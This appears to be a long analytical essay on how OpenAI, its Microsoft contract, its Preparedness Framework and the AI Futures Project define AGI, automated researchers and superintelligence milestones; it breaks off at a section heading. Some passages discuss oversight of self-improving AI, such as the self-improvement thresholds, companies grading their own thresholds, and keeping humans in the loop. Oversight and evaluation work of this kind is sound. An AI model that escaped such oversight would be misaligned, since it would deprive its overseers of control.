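The strong reading takes the harder option each time. One system has to work unsupervised for months, beat the best people in each field at no greater cost, and cover most work by every count in the table. In the invented economy, a system that did all 40 desk jobs would still have to do at least 11 more that include physical work, so it would need robots that outdo the best nurses or builders. The strong reading uses the same comparison group as Level 5, DeepMind's superintelligence. It requires the system to win at a smaller share of tasks than Level 5 does, but it includes physical work, which DeepMind's scale doesn't require.

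Any system that meets the strong reading also meets the weak one, but the first system to meet the weak reading could arrive many years earlier. METR's definition of AGI, which covers the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, falls somewhere between the two readings.

OpenAI's founders seem to have meant something fairly capable by AGI. Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to companies because companies already surpass what individual people can do. They also imagined networks of AI doctors that would cost very little and have more clinical experience than any human could accumulate. They didn't say whether AGI would have to do physical work.

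### The promise to stop competing

One of the charter's commitments depends on this definition. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

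Suppose a careful rival has an 80% chance of building AGI within two years under the weak reading and a 5% chance under the strong one. The promise would apply only under the weak reading. OpenAI would choose which reading to use and judge whether the rival was value-aligned and ahead, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

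The definition mattered most financially in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license it some "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The licence would exclude anything that counted as AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to a statement of the company's structure quoted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024).

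This gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to its later technology by declaring AGI, so Microsoft was better off with a standard that nobody would meet soon. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company was close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it.

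A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies did not disclose, set a more concrete test. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so the profit test may not have replaced the old definition. At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

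Profit is a poor measure of AGI, although it's easier to measure than intelligence. A fairly ordinary product could earn $100 billion if enough people used it for long enough, and a system that met the strong reading might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones. Because the reported test concerns the ability to generate profits, OpenAI could also have claimed that its systems met it long before earning the money, and Microsoft could have disagreed.

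In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, under a renegotiated agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end the companies' revenue sharing and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it would lose much less from a declaration than before.

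The Decoder noted in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* that the companies didn't publish who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Another part of the deal set limits on computing power, which would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared. Engineers can check such a limit before training begins, which they couldn't do with the charter's definition.

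On February 27, 2026, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved "remains the same". Under an amended agreement announced on April 27, OpenAI would make revenue-share payments to Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. In September, OpenAI's president, Brockman, confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

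Over seven years, the two companies tied terms of their agreement to the charter's definition of AGI, a sum of money and the judgment of a panel of experts, and finally to calendar dates. The dates don't measure what AI can do, but neither company can dispute whether they have passed.

### How OpenAI's own use has moved

OpenAI has also tried describing progress without a single threshold. In July 2024 it showed employees a scale of five levels, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists from a document reproduced by Bloomberg:

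1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* describes Reasoners as systems that would do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who had no tools, and Agents as systems that could spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI's executives placed the company at Level 1, close to Level 2, and called the scale a work in progress.

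Goldman noticed that AGI isn't on the list, and asked whether it was Level 5, Level 4 or some level still to come. Level 5 fits the founders' comparison of AGI to a company, but not the charter's definition. An AI that could run an entire software firm would do the work of an organization while covering only a small part of the economy. Unlike DeepMind's percentiles, the levels describe kinds of activity, so AI needn't reach them in order. AlphaFold was aiding scientific discovery (Level 4) years before AI agents could work for days (Level 3).

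OpenAI researchers wrote a paper on the scheme, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which the company had not released when WIRED reported on it in June 2025. According to WIRED, the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI while it was negotiating with Microsoft. Microsoft could have used a published scale to dispute such a declaration.

In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, and that October he called it "hugely overloaded", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

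The company's principles have shifted too. In *Our principles*, published the day before the Microsoft clause ended, Altman (2026) named five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and doesn't define it. It also omits the promise to stop competing, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the nearest equivalent, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

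Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) and Desmarais both read Altman's post as playing down AGI. The word count alone is weak evidence, since Altman still opened the list of principles with the mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and OpenAI repeated that mission in its policy agenda in June 2026. The missing definition and promise are stronger evidence. The charter was still online that June, but Altman's post doesn't mention it, so it's unclear whether the promise still binds the company. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the post's pledge to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

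OpenAI has begun to write more about superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would need a more precise definition than the charter gives for AGI.

### Whether the vagueness is useful or unavoidable

A vague definition of AGI can be useful to a company. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the AI industry critically, describes AGI as a driver of investment and enterprise sales and as a tool for marketing and recruitment. OpenAI can use the weak reading to tell customers that AGI is here or very near, and the strong reading to tell investors that the largest rewards are still to come. While the contract gave the word legal force, the vagueness was also useful in negotiations, and The Decoder complained that AGI had become a bargaining chip.

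But OpenAI may not have intended the vagueness, even though it was useful. The company wrote the charter a year before it had a contract with Microsoft, when AGI seemed remote and a rough description was enough. The vagueness also created a problem for OpenAI, because its most important commercial relationship came to depend on a term that the two sides understood differently. It could also have caused trouble in court. Siegler observed that if Musk's lawsuit went to trial, a jury might in effect have to decide what AGI is.

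One argument that nobody can define AGI sharply is that experts disagree about what it means. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that researchers in computer science, cognitive science, policy and ethics often understand the term differently. Work is also too varied to test completely, and it changes as AI takes over parts of it. The history of the Microsoft contract is fairly strong evidence for this view, because two rich companies had good reason to find a test of AGI that would settle disputes and eventually stopped looking.

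So no definition can be perfectly precise, but OpenAI could easily have made its own much more precise. It could have specified paid work as of 2018, measured in hours, stated whether physical tasks count, and compared AI with the median professional. People would still dispute borderline cases, as they do with most legal terms, but those disputes would be far narrower than the gap between the weak and strong readings. Karnofsky had already made several of these choices in 2016. OpenAI may not have thought them worth making in 2018, but by 2023 so much money was at stake that it had good reason to make them.

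Replacing AGI with a narrower goal would remove much of the ambiguity, as long as the company defined it in advance. When Altman and Pachocki set out their target for an automated AI researcher, they said they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

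## OpenAI's automated research intern and automated AI researcher

OpenAI set its two research targets in a livestream on October 28, 2025, the day it announced its renegotiated agreement with Microsoft. Altman and Pachocki said the company hoped to have an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called both dates "plausible" and the goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written summary, he called the second system a "true automated AI researcher" and warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

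Asked when AGI would happen, Altman explained why he preferred this kind of goal. He complained that the term was overloaded and said that AGI would be a "process over a number of years", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, which leaves no single moment to predict. A research target is also easier to test than AGI. Because it has a date, OpenAI can miss it, but only if OpenAI defines the target before then.

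### How the intern's job description changed

Before September 2026, most of what the public knew about the intern came from reporters' summaries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in 2025 that Pachocki wanted the intern to handle "end-to-end work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments. In his summary, Altman mentioned running such systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

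On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. In the same post, it defined a research intern as an AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks had not changed since March, but "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous", and the definition didn't mention follow-on experiments or the number of chips. The published definition is easier to meet than the earlier descriptions suggested, though some of the difference may only reflect how reporters paraphrased the goal.

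Each part of the definition keeps the requirement modest:

- "Can" sets no success rate. An AI that completed one such task in five could arguably qualify.
- "Well-defined" means that somebody has already chosen the question and worked out what an answer would look like, which is often the hardest part of research.
- "Under human direction" doesn't limit how often a person may step in.
- "Including" means that the AI must be able to do some tasks of a few days, not that it must do most of them.

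OpenAI's definition uses the skilled researcher only to measure how long a task is. OpenAI doesn't require the AI's work to be as good as that person's, and it sets no condition on speed, cost or number of copies. The word "intern" only loosely indicates how difficult the tasks are. Human interns often spend months on a single project, so in that respect the definition is less demanding than the job title suggests. But a few days of a skilled researcher's work might take an intern several weeks.

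### Evidence that bears on the definition

The most relevant evidence in OpenAI's post is the success rate of its coding agents, AI programs that write and run code for its researchers. OpenAI used an AI classifier to analyse the agents' work and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of the groups.

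OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a person a few days, but the only intervention rate it states in words is for tasks of four to eight hours, or at most one working day. Success on the shorter tasks makes success on the longer ones more plausible but doesn't establish it, because an agent has more chances to go wrong over three days and its early mistakes affect everything that follows.

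OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. The newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out that this limits how broadly anyone can interpret the results. For example, if agents attempt 100 tasks, 40 might clearly succeed, 10 clearly fail and 50 have an unclear outcome. The measured success rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 90%. Research probably produces many unclear outcomes, since it can take months to learn whether an experiment was a good one.

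People also stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so at that rate, even agents that succeeded every time would have completed fewer than half of these tasks alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human direction and people correct human interns too. But it shows how much easier the goal became without the word "autonomous".

Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, made a more direct comparison when he told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work well, but this is one employee's opinion of his employer's product. "Most tasks" could also mean the many short ones that fill an intern's day.

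### Evidence of heavy use

Much of the other data shows that OpenAI's researchers use agents a great deal. The most widely repeated figure is that, by mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explained that it comes to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. An agent could do a week's work in that time, or spend most of it on an approach that fails.

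Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In late March the figure was $14, according to Tunguz, an investor who read it off OpenAI's chart. The rise suggests that researchers found the agents more useful, but it could also reflect more expensive models or managers encouraging their use. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, nearly twelve times the median, so an average for the whole organisation is a poor guide to how much a typical member of staff uses.

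In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI linked this to the spread of Codex, its coding agent, but noted that it also had far more computing power than before. More chips would allow more experiments even if the agents had not improved.

The fall in demand for technical support is slightly better evidence of ability. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If this happened because agents now fix the problems, they are doing useful work that people used to do. But fixing research infrastructure is only a small part of a research intern's work.

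High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This doesn't count against the intern claim, because a person may do all the planning under OpenAI's definition, but it matters much more for the 2028 target.

The claim that OpenAI has an automated research intern is believable if taken literally, mainly because the definition is so easy to meet. An AI that completes a few well-specified, days-long tasks with regular human help would qualify. The published data support the narrower conclusion that agents often complete research tasks of up to a day with people stepping in.

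### OpenAI graded its own goal

Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured progress and announced the result itself. Companies normally grade their own targets, and outsiders could hardly have graded this one without access to OpenAI's internal work. A bigger problem is that OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements" but didn't specify which measurement had to reach which value, so nobody can tell what would have counted as failure.

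OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and acknowledged that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. It wrote that success rates could be more useful but are complex to develop and validate. Its figures cover most but not all agent use, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

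It also warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes 5 hours and everything else still takes 50, so the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. The other work now takes up 91% of the project's time, up from 50%, and speeding up the coding further would save at most another 5 hours.

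### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI has published much less about the 2028 target. In 2025, Pachocki said the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". He described a system that would take on larger research projects with limited human supervision, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results. In March 2026, Heaven reported that OpenAI was planning a system of many agents, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI's September post refers more briefly to an automated researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the technology behind current AI models) and alignment (the effort to make AI behave as people intend).

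Several of the bolder descriptions come from journalists. TechRadar wrote of "fully independent researchers", and Kahn wrote that the system could set its own research questions. OpenAI promises neither in its September post. Whether the AI chooses its own questions matters a lot, because choosing them well takes research taste, and agents did very little high-level planning in the September data.

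OpenAI's descriptions also don't specify how large the projects are, whether the system has to match an average researcher or an outstanding one, how often it has to succeed, or what it may cost. On a weak reading, a person proposes a month-long project, checks on it every few days, and gets a usable result about half the time. On a strong reading, the system decides what to investigate and runs for a year at the level of OpenAI's best researchers, in enough copies to replace most of them. The system in the strong reading is close to the superhuman AI researcher of *AI 2027*, while the one in the weak reading is only somewhat more capable than the intern.

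The meaning of "human supervision" in this target is also unclear. It could mean that the AI would fail without supervision, or that OpenAI would choose to keep people in charge of an AI that could manage alone. DeepMind's researchers avoid this ambiguity by rating performance and autonomy separately. OpenAI's recent statements suggest that supervision is a choice. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, OpenAI listed building the automated researcher alongside finding ways for people to stay part of the "self-improvement loop", in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Kahn, Pachocki also wrote that the main challenge was to automate research in a way that keeps people involved. If supervision is a choice, OpenAI could reach its target with a supervised system that would not need supervision.

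To avoid repeating the problem it had with the intern, OpenAI could publish a pass mark well before March 2028, such as the share of month-long projects the system must complete with one human check a week. It could also let outside researchers judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them.

### Similar job titles in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI also uses job titles to decide when its AI has become dangerous. The April 2025 version of its policy for managing severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two thresholds for AI self-improvement, called High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the policy, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026),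 a safety report from November, still assesses models against the High threshold for self-improvement.

| OpenAI's term | What it requires | Ability or effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks, including some of a few days, under human direction | Ability | None; a company goal |
| High self-improvement | The same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect | Stricter security |
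| Automated AI researcher | Larger research projects under human supervision | Ability | None; a company goal |
| Critical self-improvement | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Matching a mid-career engineer sounds harder than matching an intern, and OpenAI's ratings fit that order. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model OpenAI deployed externally that met the High threshold, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing a few days before it announced the intern, must therefore have fallen short of that threshold. But OpenAI didn't specify which model it counts as its intern, and it may have had a stronger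 one in-house.

The definitions don't guarantee this order, because the intern milestone measures ability and High measures impact across the whole research staff. A system that could do three-day research tasks but was so expensive that only ten people could use it would be an intern without reaching High. A cheap, fast agent that couldn't do tasks longer than two hours could reach High without being an intern if it helped every researcher as much as a good engineer would.

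Whether the automated AI researcher would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, which OpenAI describes as fully automated AI R&D, depends on how the 2028 target is read. On the strong reading, it probably would, and OpenAI's policy would then forbid further development until the company had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The weak reading describes a supervised system of ordinary skill, which would not cross the threshold because it is neither superhuman nor fully automated. OpenAI could therefore announce an automated AI researcher in 2028 and maintain that it is below Critical, and readers could not tell from its published definitions whether that was right.

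Both tests for Critical have weaknesses. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI never specifies what makes a research scientist superhuman, even though AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks. The speed test is much more concrete. In OpenAI's example, an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model would have to take only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. However, the framework calls this a lagging indicator. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the test confirmed that it had crossed the threshold.

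OpenAI has already applied a Critical threshold in another category, cybersecurity, with a less drastic result than a general halt. On August 7, 2026, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. Within about a month, it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra. The initial restrictions also slowed AI development less than they might appear to have. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

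OpenAI also decides for itself whether its models have reached these thresholds, and the stakes are higher than when it judges its progress toward a company goal. According to the LessWrong post, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological risks and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. The post argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because AI companies have a large financial interest in continuing. Kahn reported that Pachocki similarly wants the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

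## The AI 2027 milestones from superhuman coder to superintelligence

OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold at a "superhuman research-scientist agent" but doesn't specify what would make one superhuman. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has tried to define such a system precisely. It wrote one set of definitions for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which a fictional AI company's systems gradually take over its research. Eight months later it published a revised set that keeps several of the names but mostly lowers the standards.

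### The April 2025 definitions

The fullest definitions from 2025 come from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario. They set out four milestones:

| Milestone | Work | Skill | Speed and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Coding tasks involved in AI research | Equal to the company's best coder | 30 times the best coder's speed, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its computing power |
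| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of an AI researcher | Equal to the best human AI researcher | 30 times the speed and 30 times the agents, as for SC |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The whole job of an AI researcher | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best | 30 times the speed and 30 times the agents |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task | Above the best professional in each field by twice the gap between the median professional and the best | Not stated separately |

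Suppose an AI company employs 500 researchers, all of whom write code. To have an SC, the company must be able to run 15,000 agents on 5% of its computing power, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Together the agents could do as much coding as 450,000 copies of that coder, if the company had that much to do and could divide it up.

The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster than a person but throws most of it away might not qualify. The agents also need enough range to do equally well against other top coders with different specialities.

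The AI 2027 supplements differ on which staff to count. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) multiplies the number of research engineers by 30, not the number of researchers. If only 200 of the 500 staff were engineers, the company would need 6,000 agents instead of 15,000.

Lifland and Jurkovic also described what an AI would have to master on the way to SC. It would have to work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, with no ready-made tests and only a vague description of what to deliver. It would also have to handle several projects that must work together, and then the actual projects inside AI companies. They treated the 30-fold speed and number as a later hurdle, because an AI might match the best coders but still be slow or expensive.

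The definition of ASI is the least complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland called ASI roughly an SAR for every cognitive task, although the skill it requires is closer to that of an SIAR. They didn't specify whether the 30-fold conditions apply to ASI. The comparison group is also wider, since ASI has to surpass the best professional in a whole field, not just the best at one company.

### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

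An SC need not have research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland split AI research into experiment selection (coming up with ideas, deciding which to try, and interpreting the results) and experiment implementation (writing the code, then running and monitoring the experiments). An SC only has to excel at implementation. In the case they considered most likely, elite human scientists would direct large teams of AI coders.

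For example, a team might want to know whether a new training method helps a model understand long documents. A superhuman coder could build the dataset, write the training code and fix the run if it crashed. People would still decide whether to use the company's chips for a week to answer the question, and whether a 2% improvement meant that the method worked or that the test was too easy.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected implementation to be automated first, because examples of code are plentiful and a program can be tested within minutes. Judging whether research advances the field can take years. If this difference is large enough, turning a superhuman coder into a good researcher might require a scientific breakthrough.

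There are also reasons to expect the two abilities to arrive together. Some coding is hard to grade too, such as writing a program that does what a scientist meant, not just what they asked for. Great engineers and great scientists might also differ mainly in what they know, and AI systems know a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR or very close to one. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first SC's taste would be at least as good as that of a median researcher at a leading company, but they left this out of the definition of an SC.

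Every superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is by definition also a superhuman coder (SC), since coding is part of a researcher's job, but an SC that can't choose experiments is not an SAR.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why research taste deserves its own milestone. A company with unlimited coding labour would soon run short of computing power for experiments, and better taste gets more out of the same chips. He therefore treats taste as a multiplier, so that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from each experiment.

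### The revised set of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced five milestones to replace the original four. The group wrote that it had "basically" abandoned the term AGI in favour of more precise concepts, because people define AGI in different ways. It still uses AGI loosely for the whole set of concepts, and "AGI project" for a company trying to build AGI.

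The term AGI is a problem for forecasters, as a survey that the group cites shows. In 2023, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate all human occupations. Either milestone could serve as a definition of AGI. A machine that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year difference probably reflects the wording of the questions.

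The revised milestones each have a short definition and a more detailed test:

| Milestone | Short definition | Test, if dropped into the present day | Computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces a company's entire coding staff | Gets as much done alone as the human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI R&D | Matches the research taste of a human staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher; must also be an AC | 1% for taste, and 5% for coding |
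| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Above the top researcher by twice the gap between the median and the top | Meets that standard in standard deviations; must also be an AC | Same as SAR |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI computing power |
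| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Above the best humans by twice the gap between the median professional and the best, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of US remote jobs to that standard after three months' preparation | None stated |

An AI system is AC if a present-day company with no human coders, using 5% of its computing power to run the AI, would progress as quickly as it would with its human coders and no AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AC is still a capability milestone, because the layoffs don't have to happen. But the two versions could give different answers, because a company might choose a slightly less productive AI to save on salaries, or keep its engineers because it didn't trust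 the AI.

SAR has a smaller budget for research taste because companies currently use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) described SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This replaces the comparison with the company's own top researcher, which could matter if that researcher is only fairly good.

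TED-AI's test is about jobs in the wider economy. If the United States had 20 million remote jobs, a TED-AI would have to be able to do 19 million of them, but not all at once, since there might not be enough chips. It would have to be able to do any 1.9 million at the same time on half of the country's AI computing power. The requirement covers any 1.9 million jobs so that a developer can't pick the ones that need the least computing power.

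The AI would also have the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, so an AI that needed a year of specialised training for each job would fail. The allowance seems sensible because a new employee needs time to learn how an office works. It also separates the AI's ability from the years employers might take to adopt it.

TED-AI's test doesn't quite match its definition. Most remote jobs don't require a top expert, so an AI could do 95% of them well without equalling the best person in any of those fields. The excluded 5% could also include every AI researcher in the country, so a system could pass the test without being an SAR. Lifland and colleagues made the meaning less clear by describing TED-AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project warns that the model behind its TED-AI forecasts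 translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

The test for ASI covers the same 95% of jobs but sets a higher standard, which depends on how the median professional is defined. Some professions are tiny and highly selective, while others admit almost anyone, so the group imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained professionally for the task, and uses the median of that population. That way, a profession's size and entry requirements don't affect how good an ASI has to be.

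### What the revision loosened

The biggest change was to drop the requirement for 30 times as many coders working 30 times as fast. In the company with 500 coders, an SC has to supply as much labour as 450,000 copies of its best coder, while an AC only has to replace the 500 at their actual level of skill. Both may use 5% of the company's computing power, so an AC can be far less efficient. An SC would easily qualify as an AC, though an AC might still fall far short of an SC.

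The revised definition of SAR is weaker by the same factor. For 500 researchers, the original definition requires the labour of 450,000 top researchers, and the revised one requires the equivalent of 500. The revised definition of SIAR drops the same conditions. The definition of ASI changed less, from "every" cognitive task to "virtually all", and its test leaves out 5% of remote jobs.

These changes can make a forecaster appear to have changed their mind when they haven't. Suppose someone predicted SC for 2029 in one year's forecast and AC for 2028 in the next. The date is a year earlier, but if going from AC to SC takes a year, the forecast is the same. When the AI Futures Project introduced its new model, it avoided this problem by comparing the old and new models' dates for SC. Its quarterly updates in 2026 used AC.

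SAR is easier to misread because its name stayed the same. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company reaches SAR in August 2027. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, under a title that placed the intelligence explosion in that year "after all". The dates match, but the SAR they now expect is less demanding than the scenario's. The difference may not matter much if companies can quickly make such a system faster and cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed that the equivalent step for coding would take six or seven months of progress at the 2024 pace.

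### How far above the best researcher an SIAR is

The revised SIAR definition uses a scale based on rank. First, imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from whatever process produced the company's staff, perhaps by hiring from parallel Earths. Next, find what percentage of them the AI outperforms. Then convert that percentage into standard deviations above the median, using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If s is the result, an SIAR has to satisfy:

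s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

The median researcher is at zero on this scale, so an SIAR is three times as far above the median as the top researcher. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, they are at about 3.1 and the SIAR is at about 9.3.

| How rare the top researcher is | Top researcher | SIAR |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| One in 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

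On a normal curve, about one person in a hundred billion billion would be at least 9.3 standard deviations above the median. No real population is large enough to contain such a person, which is why the definition uses parallel Earths.

A score of 9.3 measures how rare the AI's skill would be among people, so it doesn't mean that the AI is three times as productive as the top researcher. Converting rarity into research output requires another assumption. Suppose the top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. The SIAR then gets 16 times as much as the top researcher if each extra standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor, but only 2.5 times as much if each adds the same amount. The AI Futures Project's model uses multiplication. Its estimate of the gap between median and top researchers comes mostly from surveys, as Lifland told AXRP,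 but nobody can survey people nine standard deviations above the median.

The number also depends on the size of the company. If a company with 100 researchers hired 9,900 more of the same quality, its top researcher would probably be better than before, and the SIAR standard would rise from 7.0 to about 11.2. The ASI standard avoids this problem by using an imaginary population of SAT takers, but SIAR has no such correction.

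In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had measured skill in doublings, with skill roughly meaning the value of a researcher's labour. If the top researcher is worth four median ones, the gap is two doublings. An SIAR would then be four doublings above the top researcher, or worth 16 top researchers. Doublings are easier to interpret than standard deviations, but they require an estimate of what each researcher's work is worth.

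The 2025 wording was also ambiguous. Read literally, it makes an SIAR's lead over the top researcher two doublings larger than the top researcher's lead over the median one, but a note in brackets describes it as twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The two versions agree when the top researcher is worth four median ones. If the top researcher is worth eight, that researcher's lead over the median is three doublings, so adding two makes an SIAR worth 32 top researchers, while doubling the lead makes it worth 64. The rest of the definition suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland meant to double the lead.

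### Whether research taste is one skill

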